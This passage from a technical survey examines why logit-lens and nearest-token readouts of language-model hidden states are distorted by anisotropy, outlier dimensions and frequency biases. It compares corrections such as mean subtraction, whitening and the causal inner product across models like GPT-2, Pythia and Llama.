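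In GPT-2, unlike in the five families, the shared part peaks at the last layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the states of each token type over its contexts and measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin, but at the last layer it is only 0.3 times. In Gemma-2, the ratio settles at 0.6 to 0.7. Averaging over contexts removes some of the spread, so these figures probably overstate how alike individual states are.

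None of this proves that a readout is biased. The offset is a dot product, so it would be zero for every token if the centred token vectors were all at right angles to the layer mean. In GPT-2 small, they are not all at right angles to it. The model's final normalization has a learned bias $\beta$, which the logit lens adds to the state at every layer, so each token's offset includes the same term, $\tilde u_w\cdot\beta$, at every layer. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that the dot product of the token vector and $\beta$ varies widely and is most negative for tokens with long vectors, many of which are rare.

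### Token vectors and the case of GPT-OSS-120B

In most current models, the input token vectors share much less direction than the hidden states do. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embeddings of six models:

| Model | Average cosine | Length of token mean |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
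| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The length of the token mean doesn't measure anisotropy on its own, because multiplying every token vector by 100 would make the mean 100 times longer without changing any angles. Shravan wrongly concludes from this length that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about 60 times more anisotropic than any other model in the set apart from SmolLM2. GPT-OSS-120B has an average cosine of 0.05, so its mean is only about a fifth as long as a typical token vector (the square root of 0.05 is 0.22), which is unremarkable. By the same estimate, SmolLM2's mean is two-thirds as long as its typical vector.

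The figure also comes from the wrong matrix for a readout. Shravan lists GPT-OSS-120B as using one matrix for both input and output, but the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together. A single matrix with 2,880 numbers for each of 201,088 tokens would have 0.58 billion, half that total, so the model must have two separate matrices.

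Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed the output matrix on its own and found a largest singular value, the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector, of 21.76. The mean of the rows of a matrix with $V$ rows can be no longer than this value divided by $\sqrt{V}$, which here gives $21.76/448 \approx 0.05$. The outlying mean of 21.99 is therefore absent from the matrix that produces the scores, and a term shared by every row would have cancelled even if it were there. The ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest is 1.9 in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so GPT-OSS-120B's output matrix is the least dominated by a single direction of the three.

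### Where the shared direction comes from

Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that trained word vectors have a large common mean and a few dominant directions, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. A year later, Ethayarajh found that the hidden states of transformers also crowd into shared directions, a property called anisotropy, and Gao and colleagues proposed a cause for the crowding of token vectors. Each training step pulls the correct token's vector towards the current hidden state and pushes all others away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so they are repeatedly pushed the same way. Biś and colleagues (2021) then showed that most of the anisotropy is a common shift away from the origin, because subtracting the mean left the vectors spread almost evenly.

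The pushing can't fully explain the shared direction, as *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out. For a final state $h$, the loss pulls the embedding of the correct token $t$ by $(1-p_t)h$ and pushes that of every other token $i$ by $-p_i h$. Because the probabilities sum to one, these updates add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the mean token embedding unchanged.

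Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, breaks this balance. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, and for token vectors that average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Suppose the correct token is "tea", and the model gives it a probability of 0.70, "coffee" 0.29 and a rare token 0.01. The plain updates are $0.30h$, $-0.29h$ and $-0.01h$. If Adam divides the first two by 0.5 and the third by 0.01, they become $0.60h$, $-0.58h$ and $-1.00h$, with a sum of $-0.98h$. The rare token's vector now moves furthest, and the mean of the token vectors shifts in the direction of $-h$.

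Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with a variant, Coupled Adam, that uses one average for the whole vocabulary. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the token mean fell from 82 per cent of the average token vector's length to 3 per cent. In a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, it fell from 41 to 14 per cent. The larger model's loss hardly changed, going from 2.131 to 2.129. They suspect that the remaining shift comes from using one matrix for both input and output, but they did not test this. The results are strong evidence that Adam causes much of the shift in the token vectors. That shift is harmless for dot-product readouts, though, and the hidden states have a shared direction of their own that may not be.

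Researchers dispute whether transformers must develop a shared direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, studied models to which the rare-token explanation should not apply. Character- and byte-level models were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. In speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 at every layer. Most convolutional image models, which don't use attention, were nearly isotropic.

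Godey and colleagues also added a common vector to random token vectors and fed them through an untrained transformer block. The outputs were always slightly more alike than the inputs, and a longer common vector made attention concentrate on fewer positions. During the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key, the vectors whose dot products determine attention, drifted into similar or opposite directions. Godey and colleagues argue that this drift helps attention concentrate by producing the large dot products this requires. If so, training would favour a shared direction whatever the data.

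A few months later Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, presented the large Pythia models as counterexamples. They found that these models had isotropic embedding spaces and traced this to how training had adjusted the final LayerNorm. The word "inherent" was already too strong for Godey and colleagues' own results, since one of their image transformers was isotropic and another nearly so. But the two papers may describe different places in a model, since the cosine between Pythia's hidden states is about 0.8 before the last layer. Pythia's states could share a direction for most of the network and lose it in the final normalization.

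For a lens, that would be the worst of both worlds. Write $m_\ell$ for the average state at layer $\ell$ after LayerNorm has centred and rescaled it but before the gain $\Gamma$ and bias $\beta$. Suppose that training sets $\beta = -\Gamma m_L$, so that the bias exactly cancels the shared direction at the last layer $L$. The logit lens applies the same bias at layer $\ell$ and gets the layer mean

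$$\bar z_\ell = \Gamma m_\ell + \beta = \Gamma(m_\ell - m_L).$$

This offset is zero only if the states at both layers have the same shared direction to the same extent. A model with perfectly isotropic outputs can therefore have large per-token offsets at its middle layers. A correction that training fitted to the last layer can also create an offset at a layer whose states had no shared direction.

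### Why nearest-token reading suffers more

The cosine divides each dot product by the length of the token vector, which undoes the cancellation:

$$\cos(z,u_w) = \frac{\bar u\cdot z + \tilde u_w\cdot z}{\|z\|\,\|\bar u+\tilde u_w\|}.$$

The term $\bar u\cdot z$ is still the same for every token, but the division now scales it differently for each. If the term is large, it favors the tokens whose vectors lie closest to the direction of the token mean, whatever the input.

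The four tokens above show this even with no offset. Suppose the two inputs give the states (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0), so that the layer mean is (4, 0, 0) and every token's offset is zero. By dot product, the tiger input now gives "tiger" 19, "rust" and "moss" 16, and "violin" 13. By cosine, "rust" and "moss" tie for first place at 0.94, ahead of "tiger" at 0.92, and they also come first for the violin input. Points like these, which are among the nearest neighbours of far more vectors than they should be, are called hubs.

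Subtracting the mean from both the states and the token vectors solves the problem for cosine. "Tiger" then has a cosine of 1 with its input, and the two hubs have 0. Euclidean distances don't change, because the two means are equal here and subtracting the same vector from two points leaves the distance between them the same. "Rust" is therefore still closer to the tiger state, at a distance of 1.4, than "tiger" is, at 2.

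Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg saw the effect on cosine in the small models they trained. In the training runs where logits tended to grow out of control, final states were aligned with the token mean, and subtracting that mean from every token vector sharply reduced the largest cosine between a state and any token vector. The probabilities did not change, because the subtraction shifts all of a state's logits by the same amount.

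Shravan also centres the token vectors before looking for neighbours, and calls this essential because related and random pairs otherwise look equally close. That may be true of SmolLM2, but random pairs in DeepSeek-V3-Base have an average cosine of only 0.01, which leaves little to correct. Even after centring, the nearest neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek's input embeddings were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a space or a full stop, and the top five did not include "running" or "runner". A nearest-token label can therefore reflect spelling more than meaning even when it is free of hubs.

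Learned soft prompts are a harder test of nearest-token reading. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that a researcher trains directly and feeds to the model in place of token vectors. Khashabi and colleagues, in *Prompt Waywardness* (2022), showed that its nearest tokens can be almost arbitrary. They trained prompts that solved one task while their nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text, such as the description of a different or even contradictory task, and performance stayed within 2 per cent of the best prompt of the same length. This is possible mainly because there is enough room around any sequence of tokens for vectors that make the model do something else. Anisotropy is not the main cause, so centring would not help much.

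*LatentLens* (2026) changes what the neighbours are. It runs a large collection of text through the model, stores the hidden states, and labels a new state with the words in context whose stored states lie closest. On the hidden states of images in vision–language models, this made many more states interpretable than the logit lens did. One plausible reason is that a middle-layer state has more in common with other hidden states than with any token vector, so the comparison no longer has to bridge two different means. But hubs can persist. If all states have length one and share the mean $m$, the cosine between a new state $m+\tilde h$ and a stored one $m+\tilde g$ is

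$$\|m\|^2 + m\cdot\tilde h + m\cdot\tilde g + \tilde h\cdot\tilde g.$$

For a given new state, the first two terms are constant. The third raises the scores of stored states that lean towards the mean, so there is still an offset, but now for each stored example instead of each token.

### What the corrections remove

| Correction | What it removes | Effect on dot-product order | What it may discard |
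|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the token mean | Shared term | None | Nothing that affects the order |
| Subtract the layer mean | Per-token offset | Can change it | Baseline preferences among tokens |
| Remove top components | Directions of greatest variance | Can change it | Content along those directions |
| Whiten the states | Mean and differences in variance | Can change it | How strongly the model uses each direction |
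| Causal inner product | Differences in variance among token vectors | None, if the states get the inverse change | Differences in scale between token directions |

Subtracting the layer mean from the normalized state is the most direct correction for a dot-product readout. The result shows which words score higher for this input than for an average one. The correction is unsuitable for reading the model's provisional prediction, because it discounts words that are likely in every context, including this one.

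The order of steps matters when a method also scales vectors to a common length. Yamagiwa and colleagues interpreted attention heads in GPT-2 small by projecting every token vector onto the directions a head uses and ranking tokens by the length of the projection. With unscaled vectors, the ranking mostly followed vector length, with an average rank correlation of 0.73, so rare and poorly trained tokens ranked highest. Scaling the vectors to length one changed the correlation with their original length to −0.39.

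But scaling alone also almost eliminated the relation between a token's vector and its fixed score from $\beta$, because token vectors in GPT-2 small have an average cosine of 0.52 with their mean. Centring before scaling preserved that relation and brought the correlation with length to −0.15. In the toy vocabulary, scaling alone ranks "rust" and "moss" first, while centring both sides before scaling ranks "tiger" first.

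Mu and Viswanath removed the top principal components as well as the mean, about one component for every hundred coordinates. The information this would remove from a readout depends on the model. Miyashita lists the tokens that each leading direction of an output matrix promotes most. In Gemma-2-2B, the first direction promotes English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, and the third promotes French plural adjectives. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, four of the first 14 directions mainly promote Korean characters, and Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb would remove 15. Miyashita did not subtract the mean first, so these are not exactly the directions the rule would remove, but removing them could well stop a lens from showing Korean tokens.

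A more general reason for caution is that a dominant direction may hold much of what the model has learned. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) fitted a few directions to a model's activations at several points in training and found that the gradients were much stronger along these directions than along an equal number of control directions. This suggests that learning concentrates in a small part of the space.

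Whitening avoids the choice of how many components to delete, which is why Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, prefer it. They study a test that measures social bias through cosines, such as whether male names lie closer to career words than female names do. Their correction replaces each vector $x$ with

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of 100,000 vectors from ordinary text. In GPT-2 the average cosine had been 0.997 and fell to almost zero. Over seven models and ten tests, more than 30 per cent of the results became significant or ceased to be, and the measured biases moved in both directions. A changed result is not automatically a better one, but in the most anisotropic models the whitened vectors also agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

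Whitening has a cost that these tests don't reveal. A direction with a hundredth of the typical variance gets stretched tenfold relative to the rest, even if it contains only noise. For a readout there is a further problem, since whitening the states while leaving the token vectors alone means scoring each token along $\Sigma^{-1/2}u_w$, a direction the model never uses for it. (The J-lens's built-in whitening doesn't alter the state.)

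The causal inner product, from Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), starts from the observation that a model's predictions don't fix its angles. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $b$, and replace every token vector $u$ with $Au+b$ and every normalized state $z$ with $A^{-\top}z$. Then

$$(Au+b)\cdot(A^{-\top}z) = u\cdot z + b\cdot A^{-\top}z,$$

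and since the last term is the same for every token, all probabilities stay the same. The cosines can change almost at will. Two models could thus behave identically and get different nearest-token readings.

Park and colleagues choose among these equivalent geometries by requiring that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, lie at right angles. Under their assumptions, the covariance of the token vectors $\Sigma_u$ provides a suitable measure:

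$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma_u^{-1} v.$$

Using the causal inner product amounts to whitening the token vectors with $A = \Sigma_u^{-1/2}$. If the states receive the matching change, $\Sigma_u^{1/2}z$, every dot product stays the same. The causal inner product therefore gives a principled way to compare token vectors with one another, but it cannot remove a per-token offset from the logit lens. It also depends on the choice to weight every token equally in $\Sigma_u$, so a fragment the model almost never produces counts as much as "the".

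## Whether outlier dimensions fill the readout with frequent words

In trained language models, the per-token offset tends to favour common words such as "the" and "of", though an offset could favour any words. In many models, a few dozen extreme coordinates, called outlier dimensions, produce much of this boost. They raise frequent words mostly at the last layer, so they can't explain why the tuned lens also shows frequent words near the start of the network, where the plain logit lens mostly shows rare ones.

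### Extreme values at a few tokens, or at most of them

Massive activations can ruin a readout, but only at a few positions. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found them in two fixed coordinates, at the first token of a text and at its first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. The two largest have magnitudes of about 2,622 and 1,547, while the median magnitude across all activations is 0.2.

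Suppose one state with 4,096 coordinates contains both extreme values. Its RMS is about 48. RMSNorm with a gain of one turns the extreme values into 55 and 33 and shrinks a median coordinate to 0.004. The logit lens then scores every token by two numbers that hardly change from text to text, so it should return nearly the same list for any passage.

The model's predictions depend on these massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-13B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left perplexity unchanged, so they act as constants. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations, but in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

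Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single coordinate in the input of one MLP layer. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the layer's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix that already have the extreme shape.

Outlier dimensions are extreme at most tokens, and they seem to have a different origin from massive activations. Using an earlier definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none coincided with a coordinate that had massive activations. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed most of the heavy attention on the first token in a small GPT-2, and the outlier dimensions remained. Standard softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so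 a head that finds no relevant token tends to put its weight on the first. Adding 1 to the denominator lets the total fall towards zero, and this change cut the first token's share of attention from 46 to 4 per cent.

### Large in a cosine, small in a score

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT depends heavily on two of its 768 coordinates. They searched for coordinates where both the gain and the bias of a layer's output normalization were at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers. Setting the gain and bias of the two coordinates to zero in every layer, 48 parameters in all, raised BERT's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling random pairs of coordinates left it at 2.31. When the researchers disabled the two coordinates before fine-tuning BERT for a task, the model recovered most of its performance.

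The same year, Timkey and van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few coordinates can largely determine cosine similarity. In the final layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97 per cent of the average cosine between random tokens. With those three removed, the cosines between token pairs explained only 23 per cent of the variance in the original cosines. In XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layer of either model barely changed its predictions.

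The way a logit is calculated explains how both findings can hold. Token $w$ leads token $v$ by

$$\sum_i (u_{w,i}-u_{v,i})\,z_i,$$

so an extreme coordinate $z_i$ matters only if the token vectors differ there. Suppose that the coordinate is 20 after normalization. If every token vector has 0.1 in that place, every logit rises by 2 and softmax cancels the change. If "the" has 0.3 and "moss" has 0.1, "the" gains 4 logits on "moss", which multiplies its relative probability by about 55. A coordinate can therefore dominate comparisons between hidden states and still have no effect on a dot-product readout.

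*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the values in the extreme coordinates of BERT and RoBERTa correlate with how common the token at that position was in the training data. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for one of BERT's two outlier coordinates and in the early layers for the other. These results concern the token the model is reading, whereas a vocabulary readout depends on how the coordinates relate to the tokens the model predicts.

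Puccetti and colleagues found that disabling the outliers made BERT predict frequent tokens more often, the opposite of what we would expect if the outliers promoted those tokens. But they disabled the coordinates in every layer, which also disrupted attention and most of the computation that follows. A model that can no longer use context well may predict common words more often, whatever the outliers themselves promote.

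### Why single coordinates become extreme

It is surprising that single coordinates stand out. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through full matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. A feature should therefore spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what breaks this symmetry. They measured how extreme the values were using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are far from the rest.

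Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike, and the outliers stayed. They then rotated the stream of a trained model. Its loss barely changed, which counts against the idea that the model arranges its coordinates to limit rounding errors. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The stream's kurtosis was now almost exactly 3, but the heavy tails remained in the rotated coordinates that the layers use. The remaining candidate was Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are expressed. The researchers did not claim to have proved that Adam is the cause.

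Kaul and colleagues tested the suspicion. Small GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of about 140 when trained with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight's update) and 3 with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent also gave the worst model, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that models don't need outliers. Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam's rescaling, removed the outliers with no loss of performance.

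*S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make models easier to compress, distinguishes the dominant directions, which carry meaning, from their extreme magnitudes, which come mostly from the optimizer. For example, a state (8, 0, 0, 0) and a token vector (1, 0, 0, 0) have a dot product of 8. Rotating both vectors together can turn them into (4, 4, 4, 4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which removes the outlier but leaves the dot product at 8. A model without outlier dimensions could therefore favour frequent words just as strongly.

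### What the last layer's outliers promote

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on predicted words in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They gave eight open models 100 words from each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and compared each model's top choice with the first token of the next word. They identified the outlier dimensions by median magnitude in the last-layer states for these passages. Then they either set these coordinates to zero or kept them and set all the others to zero.

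| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers | Distinct tokens, full model | Distinct tokens without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
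| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers, which made up less than 1 per cent of the coordinates, lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points and made the models predict a wider range of tokens. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. When all but its outliers were removed, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, and its predictions included only 195 different tokens. Llama's most frequent predictions in the same test were also common tokens, "in" and the comma.

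The extreme values favour these words because the output matrix has matching entries. In the columns of $W_U$ that belong to outlier dimensions, the entries often correlate strongly with token frequency, positively or negatively, whereas in most other columns the correlation is weak. With $O$ for the set of outlier dimensions, each logit splits into two sums:

$$u_w\cdot z = \sum_{i\in O}u_{w,i}z_i + \sum_{i\notin O}u_{w,i}z_i.$$

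When Pythia predicted a word that its 36 outlier dimensions favour, those dimensions contributed about as much to the word's logit as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

Macocco and colleagues found that a model predicts rare words by using its other coordinates to offset the outliers' boost to "the", not by reversing that boost. In passages where Pythia predicted "States", its outliers still added about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when it predicted "the" itself, but the remaining coordinates raised the logit of "States" even more. Adding 5 to a word's logit multiplies its relative probability by about 150, so "the" can top an intermediate layer's list merely because the other coordinates have not yet fully offset the outliers.

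Outlier dimensions should be most likely to fill the readout with frequent words in the last few layers. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, and in every model except OPT and Gemma, the last layer has many more of them than the layers before it. In Pythia, they often match spikes in the output matrix of the final MLP, which adds to the residual stream only at the end. Others match unusually large gains or biases in the final normalization. The logit lens applies those gains and biases to every layer, so part of the boost to frequent words can appear in an early readout before the model has added the rest to the residual stream.

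The preference for common words seems to develop first in training and later move into the outlier dimensions. After 500 steps, Pythia-12B had one outlier dimension, and removing it changed nothing, but the model already overused "the", "that" and "and". By step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points at that step, but by 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 5.4 at step 64,000.

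The other three models don't fit the pattern. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the words they promote sum to almost zero. OPT predicts "I" for 46,181 passages when only its outliers remain, but this looks more like a default output than a mechanism the model uses. StableLM loses much of its accuracy without its outliers, but it then predicts fewer distinct tokens, whereas the pattern implies it should predict more.

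### Where else a model stores word frequency

In GPT-2 and BERT, the bias of the final normalization also shifts predictions toward frequent words. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) compared each model's average prediction with the word frequencies in its training data. The KL divergence between the two was 0.14 for every size of GPT-2. Removing the bias raised it to 0.83 in the small model and 0.34 in the medium one, but only to 0.17 in the two largest. In GPT-2 small, the dot product of the bias with a token's vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency.

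This is the clearest case of a lens artefact, because the logit lens adds the same bias at every layer of GPT-2 small. Even a state with no information about the text would be pushed towards common words. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the states were nearly at right angles to the bias before the model added it (an average absolute cosine of 0.08), so the preference along this direction came from the bias rather than the states.

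A commenter in a 2026 forum discussion of the J-lens made a similar observation about GPT-2. The commenter reported a correlation of about 0.67 between this offset and log frequency, and argued that the offset inflates the number of concepts the J-lens appears to find. Subtracting the offset reportedly moved the top words below the median frequency in GPT-2 small, but not in GPT-2 large. This fits the weaker role of the bias in the larger models Kobayashi and colleagues tested. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models have no bias in the final normalization, so the argument does not apply to them in this form.

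A model can store frequency without such a bias and without extreme coordinates. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for one vector $d$ whose dot product with each token vector gives the logarithm of that token's frequency, up to a constant:

$$u_w\cdot d \approx \log f_w + \text{const}.$$

They found a good fit in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined, from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Computing the fit requires only the output matrix and token counts from a large body of text. In the Pythia models, the fit was poor before training and became good within a few thousand steps.

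Any final state then splits into a multiple $\lambda$ of this vector and a remainder at right angles to it. After softmax, the prediction has the form

$$p_w \propto f_w^{\lambda}\,L_w,$$

where $L_w$ is the weight that the remainder gives the token. With $\lambda = 1$, background frequency counts in full, as a prior does in Bayes' rule. At zero it has no influence, and a negative value works against common words.

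Liu and colleagues measured $\lambda$ at each position of 200 Wikipedia passages. It started high and fell as the context grew more informative. Shuffling the words of a passage kept $\lambda$ high, and when the text switched to a different article, it jumped and then fell again. In Llama-3.1-70B, $\lambda$ fell below zero once there was enough context. Frequency is therefore part of how these models handle uncertainty. Reducing $\lambda$ also improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's arithmetic, and increasing it made the answers worse.

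The frequency preference isn't purely a per-token offset, because $\lambda$ depends on the text. The average of $\lambda$, $\bar\lambda$, adds $\bar\lambda\,(u_w\cdot d)$ to every readout, up to a shift common to all tokens, and this term is part of the offset. The remaining term, $(\lambda-\bar\lambda)(u_w\cdot d)$, varies with the input. The constant contribution that Macocco and colleagues measured in the outlier dimensions would account for only the first term.

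### Are early frequent words a first guess?

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* makes the main argument that frequent words in early readouts are genuine guesses. It applies the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Pythia, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75 per cent of the time at the first layer, but only about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced roughly 80 per cent of these early predictions. The paper argues that a model without enough context does best to predict common words, and that it revises these predictions as it gains information.

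A lens could produce the same lists even if the hidden state contained no prediction. A readout that ignores the text and always gives each token its average probability would put the same common word first every time. The tuned lens could produce such a readout through its learned bias, which is the same for every text.

The paper's first control compares average probabilities. In Pythia, the tuned lens gave common tokens about the same average probability at early layers as the final output did, so it does not inflate their probability. But a readout that always gives the average probabilities would pass this test perfectly, so the control does not show whether the probability on common tokens comes from the hidden state or from the translator.

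The second control used new translators, trained with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" still came second among the top choices in early layers. This is better evidence, because a translator that had only memorized the frequency of "the" should have had much less training pressure to favour it. It isn't decisive, because the other common words still counted in full. If frequency lies along one direction, as Liu and colleagues report, a translator that adds this direction to fit "of" and "and" also raises the score of "the".

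The training loss could be the cause of the bias towards common words even though they dominate only in early layers. The paper also argues that, because every layer's translator was trained with the same loss, a bias from the loss should appear at every layer. But a translator needs a fallback mainly where it can extract little from the state, so this bias would also be confined to the early layers. The loss could likewise explain why determiners reach the top of the list around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs need about 20 layers, since a fixed list with "the" at the top would get many determiners right from the start.

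The plain logit lens shows almost the opposite. In early layers, its top choices were mostly outside the 1,000 most common tokens, and in Pythia it greatly underestimated the probability of common tokens. The paper attributes this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, and notes that nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so an arbitrary error will usually produce a rare token. Outlier dimensions that appear late could also help explain the pattern, because the model may not yet have written its preference for common words into the residual stream in a form that the output matrix can read.

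On this evidence, the early frequent words are at least as likely to come from the translator as from the hidden state, though the state may still contain a guess in another form. In Pythia, about a fifth of the early choices from the ten most common tokens match the final output. One test is to compare that share with how often always guessing a single fixed word would match. If the lens matches much more often, its choices must depend on the text.

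### Subtracting frequency without subtracting the prediction

The simplest correction is to set the outlier dimensions to zero before scoring. Doing this at the last layer lowers Qwen-14B's accuracy by 17.7 percentage points. At a middle layer, the extreme coordinates are mostly different from those at the last layer and may not favour common words. In a model like OPT, removing outlier dimensions has little effect. Timkey and van Schijndel instead subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer they tested. In a readout, however, this would also change how much each coordinate contributes to a token's score.

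Subtracting the normalization bias is more precise, because the bias is a known vector and doesn't have to be estimated. This works well for finding what an early state of GPT-2 small adds to the fixed preference. At the last layer, however, the bias is part of the prediction, and removing it raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. Subtracting the layer mean removes the average frequency preference in any model but leaves the part that varies with $\lambda$, so the corrected lists would still lean towards common words when the context is vague and towards rare ones when it is rich.

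Dividing each probability by the token's background frequency looks more thorough. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, it lowers the exponent from $\lambda$ to $\lambda-1$, which removes the preference exactly only if $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose that a model has read "She walked through" and that its $\lambda$ is 0.5. To keep the numbers small, consider three possible next tokens:

| Token | Background frequency | Weight from context | Model's prediction | Prior removed at its actual strength | Divided by full frequency |
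|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5% | 20 | **85%** | 20% | 0.4% |
| garden | 0.05% | 30 | 13% | 30% | 5.6% |
| trellis | 0.0005% | 50 | 2% | **50%** | **94.0%** |

The model's most likely next word is "the", which is a reasonable prediction. Removing the prior at its actual strength reverses the order, because "trellis" gets the largest weight from the context. That column shows which words the context favours, but it is a poor guide to what the model is about to output. Dividing by the full frequency subtracts twice as much as the model added, which makes "trellis" seem almost certain. In Llama-3.1-70B, where $\lambda$ can be negative, the same division would further penalize common words that the model has already made less likely.

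The frequencies are also uncertain. A token that appears once in the reference text gets twice the boost of one that appears twice, and such small counts are partly luck. Liu and colleagues leave out the rarest 30 per cent of the vocabulary for this reason. Fine-tuning can also change which reference text is appropriate. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the rank correlation between its bias scores and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

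Another option is to remove the leading directions of the output matrix, which often encode word frequency. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) does this when it reads the vectors that MLP units write into the residual stream. It produces separate word lists with zero, one, four and eight directions removed, and records how common the words in each list are. A researcher can then compare the lists to see whether a label such as "the" depends on the frequency direction, without assuming in advance that the direction is noise.

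## Whether growing hidden-state length changes the readout

Hidden states usually get longer with depth, but this alone can't reorder the words in a logit lens, because the final normalization divides out a state's length. Length does affect the result when a state is read by finding the nearest token embedding in Euclidean distance. Growth in a few coordinates also changes how confident a layer's readout looks, which makes probabilities hard to compare across layers.

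### Why states get longer

In GPT-2 XL, the typical hidden state gets about 4.5 per cent longer per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it almost five times as long. In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the states shrink again in the later layers.

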